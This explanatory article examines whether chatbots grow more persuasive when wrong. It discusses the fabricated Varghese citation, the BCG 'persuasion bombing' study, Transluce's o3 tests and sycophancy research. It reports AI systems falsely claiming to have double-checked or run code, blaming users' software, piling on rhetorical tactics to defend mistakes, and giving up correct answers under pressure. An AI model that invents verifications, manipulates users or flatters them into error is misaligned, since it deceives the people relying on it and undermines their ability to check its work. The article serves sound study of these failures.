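# Why chatbots can become more persuasive when their answers are wrong

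## What it means for a wrong answer to grow more persuasive

Chatbots such as ChatGPT sometimes give wrong answers, and a user who doubts one will often just ask the chatbot about it. The chatbot may correct the answer, or it may offer a longer explanation or a plain assurance, which can make the wrong answer look better supported even though nobody has checked it. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether the cause lies in the model, its training or the person reading.

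In one example from a 2023 court record, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a filing in Roberto Mata's lawsuit against the airline Avianca. The filing cited several court decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Schwartz later gave the court screenshots in which he questions the chatbot about them, and Reason's *A Lawyer's Filing "Is Replete with Citations to Non-Existent Cases"* (2023) reprints the text. When he asked whether *Varghese* was a real case, ChatGPT said yes and repeated the citation. When he asked for its source, ChatGPT apologized "for the confusion earlier", claimed "Upon double-checking" that the case existed and was in Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases, and apologized again. When he asked whether the other cases were fake, it said they were also real and could be found in "reputable legal databases".

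None of this is evidence. The citation in the first reply was what was in question. The second reply names two databases that one would expect to contain any real federal decision, but it gives no link or quotation from the opinion, and it includes an apology for a confusion that nobody had complained about. The double-checking never happened, because ChatGPT had no means of doing it, as Willison (2023) points out in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*. The third reply extends the same assurance to all the cases. Naming the databases is probably the most convincing detail, since it sounds like an invitation to check them, but Schwartz's firm had no account with either one, as the judge, Castel (2023), noted in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*.

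Evidence from outside the chat settled the matter. Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that the decision was not authentic, and its docket number belonged to a different case. Judge Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm.

The screenshots are good evidence of what a chatbot can write under questioning, but not that anyone believed it more afterwards. Schwartz's first affidavit suggested that the chatbot had talked him out of his doubts. In his later declaration, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* quotes at length, he said he questioned the chatbot only after the judge had challenged the cases, when he already "highly suspected" that *Varghese* was not real. Castel found the two accounts contradictory and held them against him.

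### How a chatbot comes to write such a reply

The program underneath a chatbot is a language model, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words). A chatbot writes one token at a time. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability in light of all the text so far, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process starts again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

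$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

"All the text so far" includes the user's questions and the chatbot's own earlier answers, true or false. *Varghese*, the invented case, was already part of the conversation when Schwartz asked about it. Willison suggests that the reply was a likely continuation, because people who are asked "are you sure you are right?" very often say they double-checked, and the training data presumably contains many such exchanges. Newer chatbots can search the web, so some of them do check, but a chatbot can still write "I double-checked" when it hasn't run a search.

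A model first acquires its probabilities in pretraining, when developers adjust it until it predicts a very large body of text well. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* argues that a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, add that most tests of language models reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty, so developers who later tune for those tests get models that guess. These arguments explain why a model gives a plausible wrong answer, but not what happens when a user objects to it.

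After pretraining, developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the standard recipe, described by Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they first tune the model to follow instructions, then train a second model, called a reward model, on people's comparisons of answers so that it can score new ones. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time rates it as good, and what score the reward model gives it. Training directly optimises only the score. If hurried raters miss an error, a reward model that imitates them is likely to miss it too.

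For mathematics and programming, developers can do without the human ratings. Outcome-based reinforcement learning, which most papers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with an automatic check. In the simplest version, described in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), an answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes a small system, nanochat, in which a program extracts the final number from the model's answer to a maths problem and compares it with the correct one. According to the same paper, such rewards push a model towards "genuine procedural understanding". That may be true, but the program in this example checks only the final number, so a muddled answer that ends in the right number gets the same reward as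 a clear one.

Models with this kind of training usually write a reasoning trace before the answer. Users often see only the answer, or the answer with a summary of the trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all show what appears to be a summary. A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, is a justification that a model writes once the answer is fixed, and it need not have any connection with how the answer was reached. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 solved the problems and a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations.

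### Three claims and the measurements they need

The claim that chatbots are more persuasive when they are wrong can mean at least three things, and people often cite evidence for one as support for another.

"More persuasive" can mean that wrong answers persuade people more than right ones do. To test this, researchers need to compare arguments for true and false answers to similar questions, measuring belief before and after each argument. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Their participants answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with a language model instructed to argue for one option, and answered again. The researchers recorded how much confidence changed and whether the participant finally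 chose the option the model had argued for.

Assigning the model a side matters because, in ordinary use, wrong answers are more common on hard questions, where people have little knowledge to judge them by. A raw comparison of right and wrong answers can therefore be misleading. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from a fictitious AI system. When the system gave only an answer, with no explanation or sources, they agreed with it 67.2% of the time if it was right and 78.2% if it was wrong. The researchers say this gap probably comes from their choice of questions. They had deliberately picked ones that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong option was the more plausible one even before the system gave an answer.

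A second meaning is that a given wrong answer becomes more persuasive as the conversation goes on. The ideal study would record how confident readers say they are after every reply. It would also need control conversations, some in which the answer is right and some in which the chatbot merely repeats itself, since people may grow surer of anything they have spent time on. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, reports on a log of 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants. In it, Steven Randazzo and colleagues observed what they call persuasion bombing, in which a model defends its answer more and more forcefully when a user tries to validate it. Such a log records what the model wrote, but whether the consultants believed it more with each round would have to be measured separately.

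A small interview study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* comes closer. Sixteen people each solved three tasks with ChatGPT, then went back over them with suggested follow-ups such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". Across 47 completed pairs of attempts, confidence rose in 19, fell in 8 and stayed the same in 20, while only 3 final answers changed. Some people said they felt surer because they had seen ChatGPT give the same answer several times, which is roughly what the claim predicts. But some felt surer because they had checked sources, which is a good reason, and the figures pool right answers with wrong ones. The researchers present the numbers only as context.

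The remaining claim is that training raises people's approval of wrong answers without making the answers more accurate. Wen and colleagues took answers to the same questions from one model before and after RLHF, scored them against known solutions, and had people judge them within a time limit of three minutes for questions about a long text and ten minutes for computer programs. They then measured how often people approved of wrong answers, using only the questions that both versions got wrong. Without that restriction, the approval rate could rise even if no single wrong answer had become more convincing, because training might simply have removed the obvious mistakes and left the ones that are harder to spot.

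One of these claims can be true while another is false. Training might double the rate at which people accept wrong answers, yet people might still accept right answers more often. Or wrong answers might be no more persuasive than right ones on first reading, but become more persuasive each time a user asks about them.

### Counting the errors that people accept

The false acceptance rate, which Wen and colleagues call the human false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that people judge to be correct. It is calculated over wrong answers only, so it is separate from how often the model is wrong. In the invented example below, a chatbot gives 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and readers see them either with or without an explanation.

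| What readers see | Right answers accepted (of 60) | Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 36 | 16 | 40% |
| Answer with explanation | 48 | 24 | 60% |

The explanation raises acceptance by 20 percentage points for right and wrong answers alike, so readers accept more answers but are no better at telling which are right. Their total of correct judgements still rises from 60 to 64, because this chatbot is right more often than it is wrong. Anyone who looked only at that total would wrongly conclude that explanations help people judge answers.

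Real data show a similar but less tidy pattern. In the 308-person experiment, adding an explanation to an answer without sources raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%.

Palod and colleagues use a related measure, false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Its denominator is accepted answers, while that of the false acceptance rate is wrong answers. In the invented table, false trust rises only from 31% to 33%, while the false acceptance rate rises from 40% to 60%. The two can also move in opposite directions. In the study by Palod and colleagues, where half of the AI's answers were wrong, false trust was 47.3% for bare answers and 43.9% for answers with a post-hoc explanation, which looks like an improvement. But the false acceptance rate, calculated from the same figures, rose from about 54% to about 58%.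 With 25 participants in each group, both shifts are weak evidence. Still, readers can't assess a claim that explanations "increase misplaced trust" without knowing which denominator it uses.

### The main accounts

According to the persuasion-bombing account, a chatbot defends its answer harder when a user pushes back with a doubt, question or objection. Work on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, instead suggests that chatbots mostly give in when challenged, even when they were right. Another explanation is that readers may mistake length and fluency for accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2024) report that longer explanations raised users' confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Other explanations concern training. Wen and colleagues focus on RLHF, which can reward convincing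 errors. Outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, may make wrong answers longer as a side effect. It is also possible that a model defends an answer mainly because the answer is already in the text it has to continue, which would not require training to have rewarded persuasion.

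## The view that questioning a chatbot makes it argue harder

Companies that use AI often rely on a "human in the loop", an employee who checks the output before anyone acts on it. The easiest way to check is to question the chatbot. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a working paper by Steven Randazzo and others, argues that this can make things worse, because questions can set off "persuasion bombing", in which the chatbot argues harder for its answer. If this is right, employees who question the chatbot more will also face more persuasion.

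The evidence for this view comes from consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), who used GPT-4 on a business case about a fictitious company with several clothing brands. They had to use financial data and interview notes to recommend one brand for investment. The case came from a larger experiment on AI in consulting, whose designers chose it because they expected it to be too hard for GPT-4. According to the investor Tunguz, consultants who used AI on this kind of problem were 19 percentage points less likely to produce a correct solution. So a consultant who doubted GPT-4's recommendation often had good reason to.

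The researchers logged the conversations and looked for places where consultants tried to validate GPT-4's output. A newsletter from Skills4Good AI, a company that sells courses on auditing AI, lists the consultants' methods as fact-checking, exposing inconsistencies and disagreeing directly. For example, a consultant might ask where a growth figure came from, point out that two tables conflict, or argue for a different brand. The researchers then coded the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

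### How the replies changed

Walsh describes an escalation in three stages. When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first sent large amounts of supporting statistics and other information. The consultants had not asked for this material, according to the abstract of *Validating LLM Output?*, the researchers' own MIT Sloan Management Review article about the study. If the consultant pressed further, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort and openness, but the recommendation stayed the same. After still more questions, GPT-4 used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, logic and its rapport with the user. Walsh writes that by then the exchange was closer to a sales pitch than to joint decision-making.

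In an invented example, GPT-4 recommends the menswear brand, and the consultant objects that menswear sales have been flat for three years. GPT-4 replies with a table comparing all the brands on profit margin, market size and customer loyalty. When the consultant repeats the objection, GPT-4 apologises for being unclear, praises the question and assures the consultant that it has considered all the data. After the third objection, it writes out a long calculation and concludes that "we" can be confident in menswear. The consultant has far more to read but still no answer about the flat sales.

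The researchers identified 14 tactics and grouped them under Aristotle's three types of rhetorical appeal. Appeals to credibility (*ethos*) included conspicuous calculations, apologies that treated an error as minor, and attempts to shift responsibility. In one reply, GPT-4 apologised for the confusion and added that "it seems you did not provide any financial data". Appeals to logic (*logos*) included comparisons backed by data and figures that looked precise. If GPT-4 writes that a brand will grow by 7.3% a year, the decimal makes the forecast look carefully analysed, even if it rests on a number that the consultant has just disputed. Appeals to emotion (*pathos*) included echoing the user's language, writing as "we" and agreeing with the user, as in "You are correct in your assessment".

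That last example shows why the coding is hard to interpret. A chatbot that was honestly correcting itself might also apologise, tell the user they were right and show a new calculation. Walsh lists apologies both among the emotional replies of the middle stage and among the appeals to credibility, so the same apology can count in two places. Persuasion bombing differs from a correction in that the chatbot keeps its original recommendation, and Walsh reports that it did.

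Skills4Good AI goes further and claims that the pattern held "without exception" across 132 attempts at validation. If this means that GPT-4 never changed its answer, it is surprising, because chatbots give way to users fairly often in other research. But the claim may only mean that every reply to a challenge contained at least one of 14 broadly defined tactics. That would be much less surprising, since nearly all replies to a sceptical question include an apology, calculation, comparison or friendly phrase.

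### How many people pushed back

Published accounts of the study differ on the number of consultants. Walsh gives 72, while Stackpole's Harvard Business Review article, *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026), gives 244. Skills4Good AI also gives 244, along with the 132 attempts.

The figures are consistent if 244 consultants worked on the case with GPT-4 and 72 of them made a total of 132 attempts to validate its output. Walsh's summary supports this reading, since it describes the 72 as consultants "who attempted to validate GPT-4 outputs". The 132 is less certain because it comes from a company that sells training.

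The 4,339 logged prompts probably come from all 244 people, although Walsh's article seems to attribute them to the 72. In a Fortune article (2026), members of the research team report nearly 5,000 interactions from 244 consultants. The logged prompts would average about 18 per person across all 244, which is believable for a single business case, compared with about 60 each across 72 people.

If this reconstruction is right, it weakens the evidence for escalation. The 72 validators made 132 attempts, or about 1.8 each. Every validator made at least one, which leaves 60 further attempts, and reaching a third attempt takes two of those. So at most 30 people can have challenged GPT-4 three times or more, and the true number is probably lower. All 72 people could have provided evidence that GPT-4 adds data when questioned, but only a minority could have shown what happens when someone keeps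 questioning it. An "attempt" might cover several prompts on the same point, in which case there would be more long exchanges than this.

Everyone also worked on the same case, so if something in it, such as a misleading column in the financial data, led GPT-4 to favour one brand, it could have affected dozens of conversations. Seventy-two conversations about one case can show that a behaviour recurs across users, but not how GPT-4 would respond to doubts about a medical question or a piece of code.

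### Does asking for reasons simply produce reasons?

The education writer Stephen Downes (2026) raised several objections soon after the study came out. He considered the Greek rhetorical scheme outdated, along with the model, GPT-4, which dates from 2023. He also doubted that the case had a correct answer, and remarked that a business student might defend a recommendation against a professor in much the same way. He argued that language models imitate how people respond when told to "validate" an answer, so one would expect them to defend it.

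The larger experiment partly answers the doubt about whether the case had a correct answer. Its graders, some of them BCG consultants, marked recommendations as right or wrong, and the 19-point difference depends on those grades. But the graders were applying a solution chosen by the case's writers. A recommendation to invest in one brand over another, unlike a sum, is open to argument, and a consultant could have had sensible reasons for a choice that was marked wrong. If so, some of what the researchers coded as persuasion may have been ordinary disagreement about a business problem.

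Downes's point about validation seems harder to answer. "Validate" is the researchers' word for what the consultants were doing, and nothing suggests that the consultants used it in their prompts. But Walsh says that many of the exchanges involved requests for "further clarification or justification", and GPT-4 would be unhelpful if it didn't respond to a request for justification with more argument. The objection is weaker for the consultants who exposed an inconsistency or argued for another brand. A useful reply to them would address the inconsistency or compare the two brands fairly, and new statistics in favour of the original choice do neither. How much of the evidence Downes's objection undermines therefore depends on how many of the attempts were of each type, and the public accounts don't include that breakdown.

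A related problem is the lack of a comparison. Showing that doubt causes the escalation would require knowing how GPT-4 replies to a neutral follow-up, such as "tell me more about the menswear brand", since it might send just as many statistics. It would also help to compare its replies when the original recommendation was right and when it was wrong. A good adviser should defend a correct answer with data, but the coding scheme would give that defence the same labels as a defence of a mistake.

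Even the widening range of tactics could be partly an effect of counting. Suppose GPT-4 used three of the 14 tactics in every reply, chosen at random, and never escalated. A coder who counted the different tactics seen so far would find 3 after one reply, about 5.4 on average after two and about 7.2 after three. The count would grow because there was more text. Counting the tactics in each reply separately would avoid this problem, and the researchers may have done so.

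They also have a theory of why GPT-4 behaves this way. Lifshitz told Walsh that its logic is "designed for adoption and stickiness". Companies may build chatbots this way, but we can't establish that from a log of conversations with one model. The same replies could come from a model that had learned to be thorough and polite but was bad at detecting its own mistakes.

### Whether the consultants believed it

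Walsh reports no measure of the consultants' confidence before and after each reply. MIT Sloan Management Review's abstract is appropriately careful, saying that the unrequested material "could overwhelm them" and lead them to override their own judgement. Later coverage is less careful. The business writers Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them*, claim that people sometimes "end up more convinced precisely because they engaged more deeply". By November 2026, Newsroom America's *Harvard Gazette Highlights 'Persuasion Bombing' Risk as AI Spreads in Workplaces* said persuasion bombing can make experts go along with mistakes. That may well happen, but a study of tactics doesn't measure how often.

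Randazzo told Walsh that the user ends up either persuaded or "just simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. A tired consultant might submit GPT-4's recommendation while privately thinking it was wrong. The final recommendation alone would not distinguish that consultant from one who had been persuaded, but a measure of confidence would.

Persuasion is unlikely to be the main explanation for the 19-point drop in correct solutions, so the drop isn't good evidence that the persuasion worked. The 244 consultants appear to be the AI users in that comparison, and the 72 validators make up about 30% of them. If persuasion bombing affected only the validators, their rate of correct solutions would have had to fall by about 64 percentage points (19 ÷ 0.295) to account for the whole drop.

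A simpler explanation is that many consultants never questioned GPT-4. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, summarises a companion paper by several of the same researchers, based on more than 200 BCG consultants doing the same strategic task. The researchers classed 27% of the consultants as "self-automators", who pasted in all the data, asked for a solution in one or two prompts and accepted the result with little or no editing. Of these, 44% changed nothing. Persuasion bombing can't have misled the self-automators, because they never challenged GPT-4's answers.

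The same paper has a finding that fits the persuasion-bombing account better. The most accurate recommendations came from the 14% of consultants whom the researchers call "centaurs". They used GPT-4 for limited jobs, such as supplying a formula for market growth, and did the analysis themselves. One consultant took the formula and ran the calculation in Excel. The largest group, at 60%, were "cyborgs", who worked through the whole problem in conversation with GPT-4 and often validated its answers and pushed back. Perhaps GPT-4 talked some of the cyborgs into mistakes during these long conversations. But the consultants chose their own way of working, and those who already knew how to solve the case may well have felt more able to do it without much help.

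Other experiments do measure persuasion directly, and they suggest that at least one of the tactics is effective. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans, who included professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The researchers traced much of the advantage to how quickly the AI could produce large amounts of information. When they coached the human experts and limited the AI to human speed and message length, the experts could match it.

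GPT-4 also produced a lot of information when the consultants first questioned it, so the statistics may have changed some minds. But Hackenburg and colleagues studied attempts to persuade people, whereas a BCG consultant who pushed back had already found something suspicious in GPT-4's work. That consultant might distrust the new statistics too. Or they might assume that nobody could produce so much support for a bad recommendation, which would be a mistake, since GPT-4 can do so in seconds. The BCG study doesn't show which reaction is more common.

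### A clearer case from o3

Some of these difficulties disappear when the question has a definite answer. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which tested a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often claimed to have run some. When users challenged these claims, it tended to defend them by making up more.

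One exchange concerned modular arithmetic, which deals with remainders (17 mod 5 is 2, because dividing 17 by 5 leaves 2 over). A user can settle such a question with one line of code. o3 gave a wrong result, and when the user questioned it, o3 stood by its answer and falsely claimed to have re-checked the calculation. When the user's own software gave a different result, o3 blamed the software. The user still wasn't satisfied, and o3 claimed to have verified the result three times. It stopped defending its answer after the user showed it the real output.

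Much of this resembles what the BCG researchers coded as appeals to credibility. The invented re-check is a claim of effort, and blaming the user's software shifts responsibility, like GPT-4's reply that the consultant had provided no financial data. But this case is easier to judge, because the result was wrong and the checks never took place, so nobody has to decide whether a reply was too persuasive or whether the recommendation was defensible. Three independent verifications would have been better evidence than one if they had happened, so o3's account of its work became stronger even though there was still no evidence for its answer.

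The exchange also answers part of Downes's objection. A user who reports that a program gives a different number is offering evidence against the answer, not asking o3 to justify it. O3 could have helped by redoing the calculation or admitting that it can't run code. A person in its place might well suspect a bug in the program, but would normally ask to see the program first.

The o3 tests are also limited as evidence about chatbots in general. Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3. It was looking for false claims of this kind and used AI agents as well as people to draw them out, so we can't estimate from the transcripts how often an ordinary user would encounter one. The person asking about modular arithmetic was in a position to know the answer, so that exchange, like Schwartz's screenshots, isn't evidence that anyone was persuaded.

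Transluce compared o3 with other models and found that OpenAI's reasoning models falsely claimed to have run code more often than its GPT models did. It suggested that rewarding correct final answers during training might be partly responsible. If so, o3's invented checks and GPT-4's persuasive language may have different causes, even though a user would experience both as a chatbot arguing back.

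o3 kept defending its answer when questioned and when told that other software disagreed, but it gave in when shown the software's output. The BCG consultants had no equivalent evidence to show GPT-4, because no program can calculate which brand is the right investment. Some of GPT-4's persistence may therefore come from the kind of question it was answering. If a consultant pointed to flat sales, GPT-4 could always reply that some other consideration mattered more.

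### Whether newer models do the same

The BCG study used a model three generations of training behind the chatbots people now use at work. No direct replication with a model from 2025 or 2026 appears to have come out, though the study would be fairly easy to repeat because the case and the coding scheme already exist.

The closest newer research mostly suggests the opposite. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* tested how models' positions change over several turns of persuasion towards or away from the right answer. It reports a "concerning trend" towards sycophancy in newer models.

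*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested models on both factual knowledge and safety. University of Arizona News (2026) described an assessment of seven models that gave in to pressure and argument from misinformed users.

These results don't rule out persuasion bombing, since a chatbot might argue back when a user asks for its reasons and give way when the user insists on a different answer. But some of the BCG consultants did argue for alternatives, and GPT-4 reportedly held its position even then. Repeating the study with a current model would show whether that was specific to GPT-4, the clothing-brand case or the way the consultants put their objections. It would also help readers judge how much weight to give the researchers' main recommendation, to move the checking out of the conversation, for example by giving it to a second model.

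## The view that chatbots mostly give way when challenged

Researchers who systematically challenge chatbots tend to find sycophancy. If that is the usual pattern, GPT-4's persistence with the BCG consultants was unusual, and a user who objects to an answer is more likely to get agreement than an attempt to persuade them. There is far more evidence for this view than for persuasion bombing, and most of it comes from questions with known answers.

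### How the wording of an objection matters

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight language models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, logic and common sense. They kept the questions on which a model disagreed with another model, and used the other model's answer as the user's objection. The first model had been right about half the time, and the objection contained the right answer whenever it had been wrong. The table shows how often, on average, the models switched to the other model's answer (C).

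| What the model received | Switched when first right | Switched when first wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% |
| A full argument for C, formally presented | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| A short remark on where the reasoning went wrong | 38.1% | 58.8% |
| Half of the argument for C, formally presented | 34.3% | 51.9% |
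| Only the answer C, formally presented | 16.4% | 31.7% |

A flat statement with no argument made the models switch answers more often than a complete argument did. It was also the most harmful, since about 45% of the switches it caused replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Kim and Khashabi report a "correction rate" of 17.1% for this wording. That figure is the gap between the two columns, not the share of switches that were corrections, which was about 55%. Llama 3.3 70B switched almost as often when its first answer was right (97.5% of cases) as when it was wrong (97.8%).

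Kim and Khashabi attribute the effect to casual assertiveness, but they did not test why it would work. A casual tone can't be enough, because "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" is just as casual and moved the models much less. Some of the difference between the flat statement and the formal version may arise because only the formal prompt included an instruction to take the model's "prior analysis into account". "The answer should be C" may also sound like someone reading from an answer key, in which case switching would be fairly sensible.

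The models did best when nobody objected. Kim and Khashabi also showed each model both answers side by side and asked it to pick the better one. The models chose the rival answer in about 31% of cases where their own answer was right and 56% where it was wrong, a wider gap than any of the objections produced.

### Climate facts under pressure

In November 2026 UNESCO and University College London presented a study of AI and climate information at the COP31 climate conference. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and then by offering fabricated evidence. Every model gave way, and some ended up agreeing with falsehoods, for example by denying that climate change is mainly due to carbon dioxide.

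Press coverage makes the models seem to give way more often than they did. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, writes that every model gave up on correct answers after repeated prompting. But Heath also reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, so most of the answers must have stayed the same. Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, adds that, of the answers that changed, roughly eight in ten did so at the first sign of disagreement. If all the answers were correct at the start, the models abandoned about a quarter of them at the first objection and about a third in total.

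The researchers used fabricated evidence last, when only the answers that were harder to change remained, so we can't conclude that it is weaker than simple disagreement.

Findings on contested science differ. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that models did not respond to users' scepticism with false balance, meaning they did not present settled science as an open dispute. This may be because a user can be sceptical about climate science without contradicting a particular answer. The paper also warns that some models hold their position for the wrong reasons and may not continue to do so.

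### Why the rates differ so much

Models can react very differently to the same words. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), researchers replied "You are wrong!" to models' answers and compared the number of correct answers before and after. It fell from 169 to 166 for Gemini 3 Pro, from 133 to 114 for GPT-5.2 and from 131 to 49 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 71% of its correct answers and Gemini 3 Pro 8%. All three have since been succeeded by newer models, but they were recent when the paper came out in March 2026, so age alone doesn't explain why they gave way.

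Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found that which models are most sycophantic depends on what the user says. They gave eleven models short moral scenarios and asked whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. Then they replayed each conversation twice, once with a one-line objection added and once without it, and asked for a fresh verdict each time. The difference between the two replays is the effect of the objection. The replay without the objection is needed because models sometimes change an answer when merely asked again. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time.

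Some of the objections asserted the opposite verdict, for example by saying that the user was fairly confident the action was wrong. Others disputed the answer without offering another. GPT-5 mini moved by 38.1 percentage points when the user stated a fairly confident opposite opinion, but by only 4.7 when the user mildly disputed the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved by 2.9 points for the opinion and 15.2 for the dispute. Across ten models, the rankings under the two kinds of objection had a correlation of about zero, so a model that changes its answer little when users assert the opposite may still change it more when they only dispute it.

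How often a chatbot gives way also depends on the questions it is asked. Huang and Zhang asked each question many times and found that an opposing opinion moved a model about 40 points more when its own answers were split than when they were always the same. Kim and Khashabi used only questions on which models disagreed. These are probably less settled than average, so their rates of giving way are likely to be higher than a user would see on ordinary questions. University of Arizona News reports on an assessment of seven older models, all of which were more susceptible to misinformation on obscure topics.

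The Arizona researchers also saw some models go back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, a behavior they called "reverberation". With such a model, the measured rate depends partly on when the researchers stop the conversation. Grading can distort the rate too. DeepSeek-R1 was rated the most persuadable of the seven models mostly because its sarcastic replies were hard to interpret.

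### When the first answer is wrong

The climate study began with correct answers, so every change it counted was for the worse. It didn't test whether the same models would have defended a wrong answer.

Studies that include wrong answers give mixed results. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged two very small models on trivia questions. The models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about 42% and 43% of episodes, but they corrected only about 13% of wrong answers after the same objections. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found more improvement when researchers objected without giving a reason and allowed a reply of up to 1,024 tokens. Under those conditions, Qwen3-4B corrected 43% of its wrong answers, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. When replies were limited to 96 tokens, or a few sentences,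 the objection left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower.

Whether objecting helps overall depends on how often the model was right beforehand. Suppose it answers a share $a$ of questions correctly, abandons a share $c$ of its right answers for wrong ones when challenged, and corrects a share $r$ of its wrong ones. Its accuracy afterwards is

$$a(1-c)+(1-a)r$$

which is higher than $a$ only if

$$a<\frac{r}{r+c}$$

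Challenging every answer would improve models like Aamir and Bin Adil's if they were right less than about 24% of the time, and harm them if they were right more often. For the flat statement in Kim and Khashabi's experiment, this threshold is about 55%, even though the user always had the right answer when the model was wrong. Most chatbots are right well over 55% of the time on everyday questions, so a user who contradicts every answer will usually make the answers worse.

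The finding about reply length complicates the persuasion-bombing account. The BCG researchers treated added calculations and data as persuasive tactics, but these can also help a model find its mistake. Huang and Zhang saw this happen on arithmetic problems. With no objection, 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies contained visible numerical working. After four of the six civil objections, the share rose to between 70% and 91%, and most of those replies ended on the correct side.

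Claude Haiku 4.5 responded differently to the same problems. In one conversation, it had traced a calculation through 54 rounds and reached the correct side. After the user expressed a fairly confident opposite view, it announced a recalculation, showed none, and gave a new, wrong value that supported the user. ChatGPT's "double-checking" of the *Varghese* case and o3's invented verifications also never took place, but those claims supported the chatbots' original answers, whereas Haiku's justified abandoning its answer.

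There is also some evidence that models defend their mistakes. A researcher writing in Stuff (2026) asked ChatGPT about a reference to Hitler in the film *Good Will Hunting*. The film has no such scene, but ChatGPT described one in detail. The researcher's group then asked five leading models about other scenes that don't exist, and found that a model may defend its description even when the user challenges it with facts. ChatGPT's mistake began when it accepted the user's false premise, so it is hard to classify such a conversation as either giving way or standing firm.

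Huang and Zhang's arithmetic experiment suggests that a chatbot's mistakes are harder to correct when they come with worked solutions. They planted worked solutions containing an error in conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and then disputed the result. The model corrected the error in 57% of replies to one wording of the objection and 38% of replies to another. The objections were less effective, by 29 and 41 percentage points, than when the wrong value appeared without working. They tested only one model on 21 problem types, so the finding may not extend far beyond arithmetic.

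### Whether a chatbot can both argue and surrender

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Many of the consultants were asking GPT-4 for reasons, but none of the sycophancy tests above measures the effect of a plain request for reasons. Even Kim and Khashabi's "Are you sure?" prompt goes on to name a rival answer.

The tests also make it easier to get a chatbot to give way and easier to see when it does. Huang and Zhang end every follow-up by asking for a verdict in a fixed form, and multiple-choice questions offer other answers to switch to. A consultant who asked GPT-4 where a growth figure came from was not asking it to choose a brand again, so it could write at length without reconsidering its choice.

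The findings still partly conflict, since GPT-4 reportedly kept to its answers even when the consultants directly disagreed, while GPT-4.1, a later model, gave up 82% of its wrong answers when Kim and Khashabi's user flatly stated the right one. Perhaps GPT-4 was less likely to change its answers, or perhaps the consultants disagreed more tentatively. The type of task probably mattered too, since the consultants worked on an open-ended business case, and a multiple-choice question leaves little to argue about once the user has named the right option.

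When a chatbot gives way to a user who is wrong, it can also make the wrong answer look better supported by supplying an argument for it. Kim and Khashabi noticed in their logs that the models seldom apologised and instead altered or discarded their earlier reasoning to fit the user's answer.

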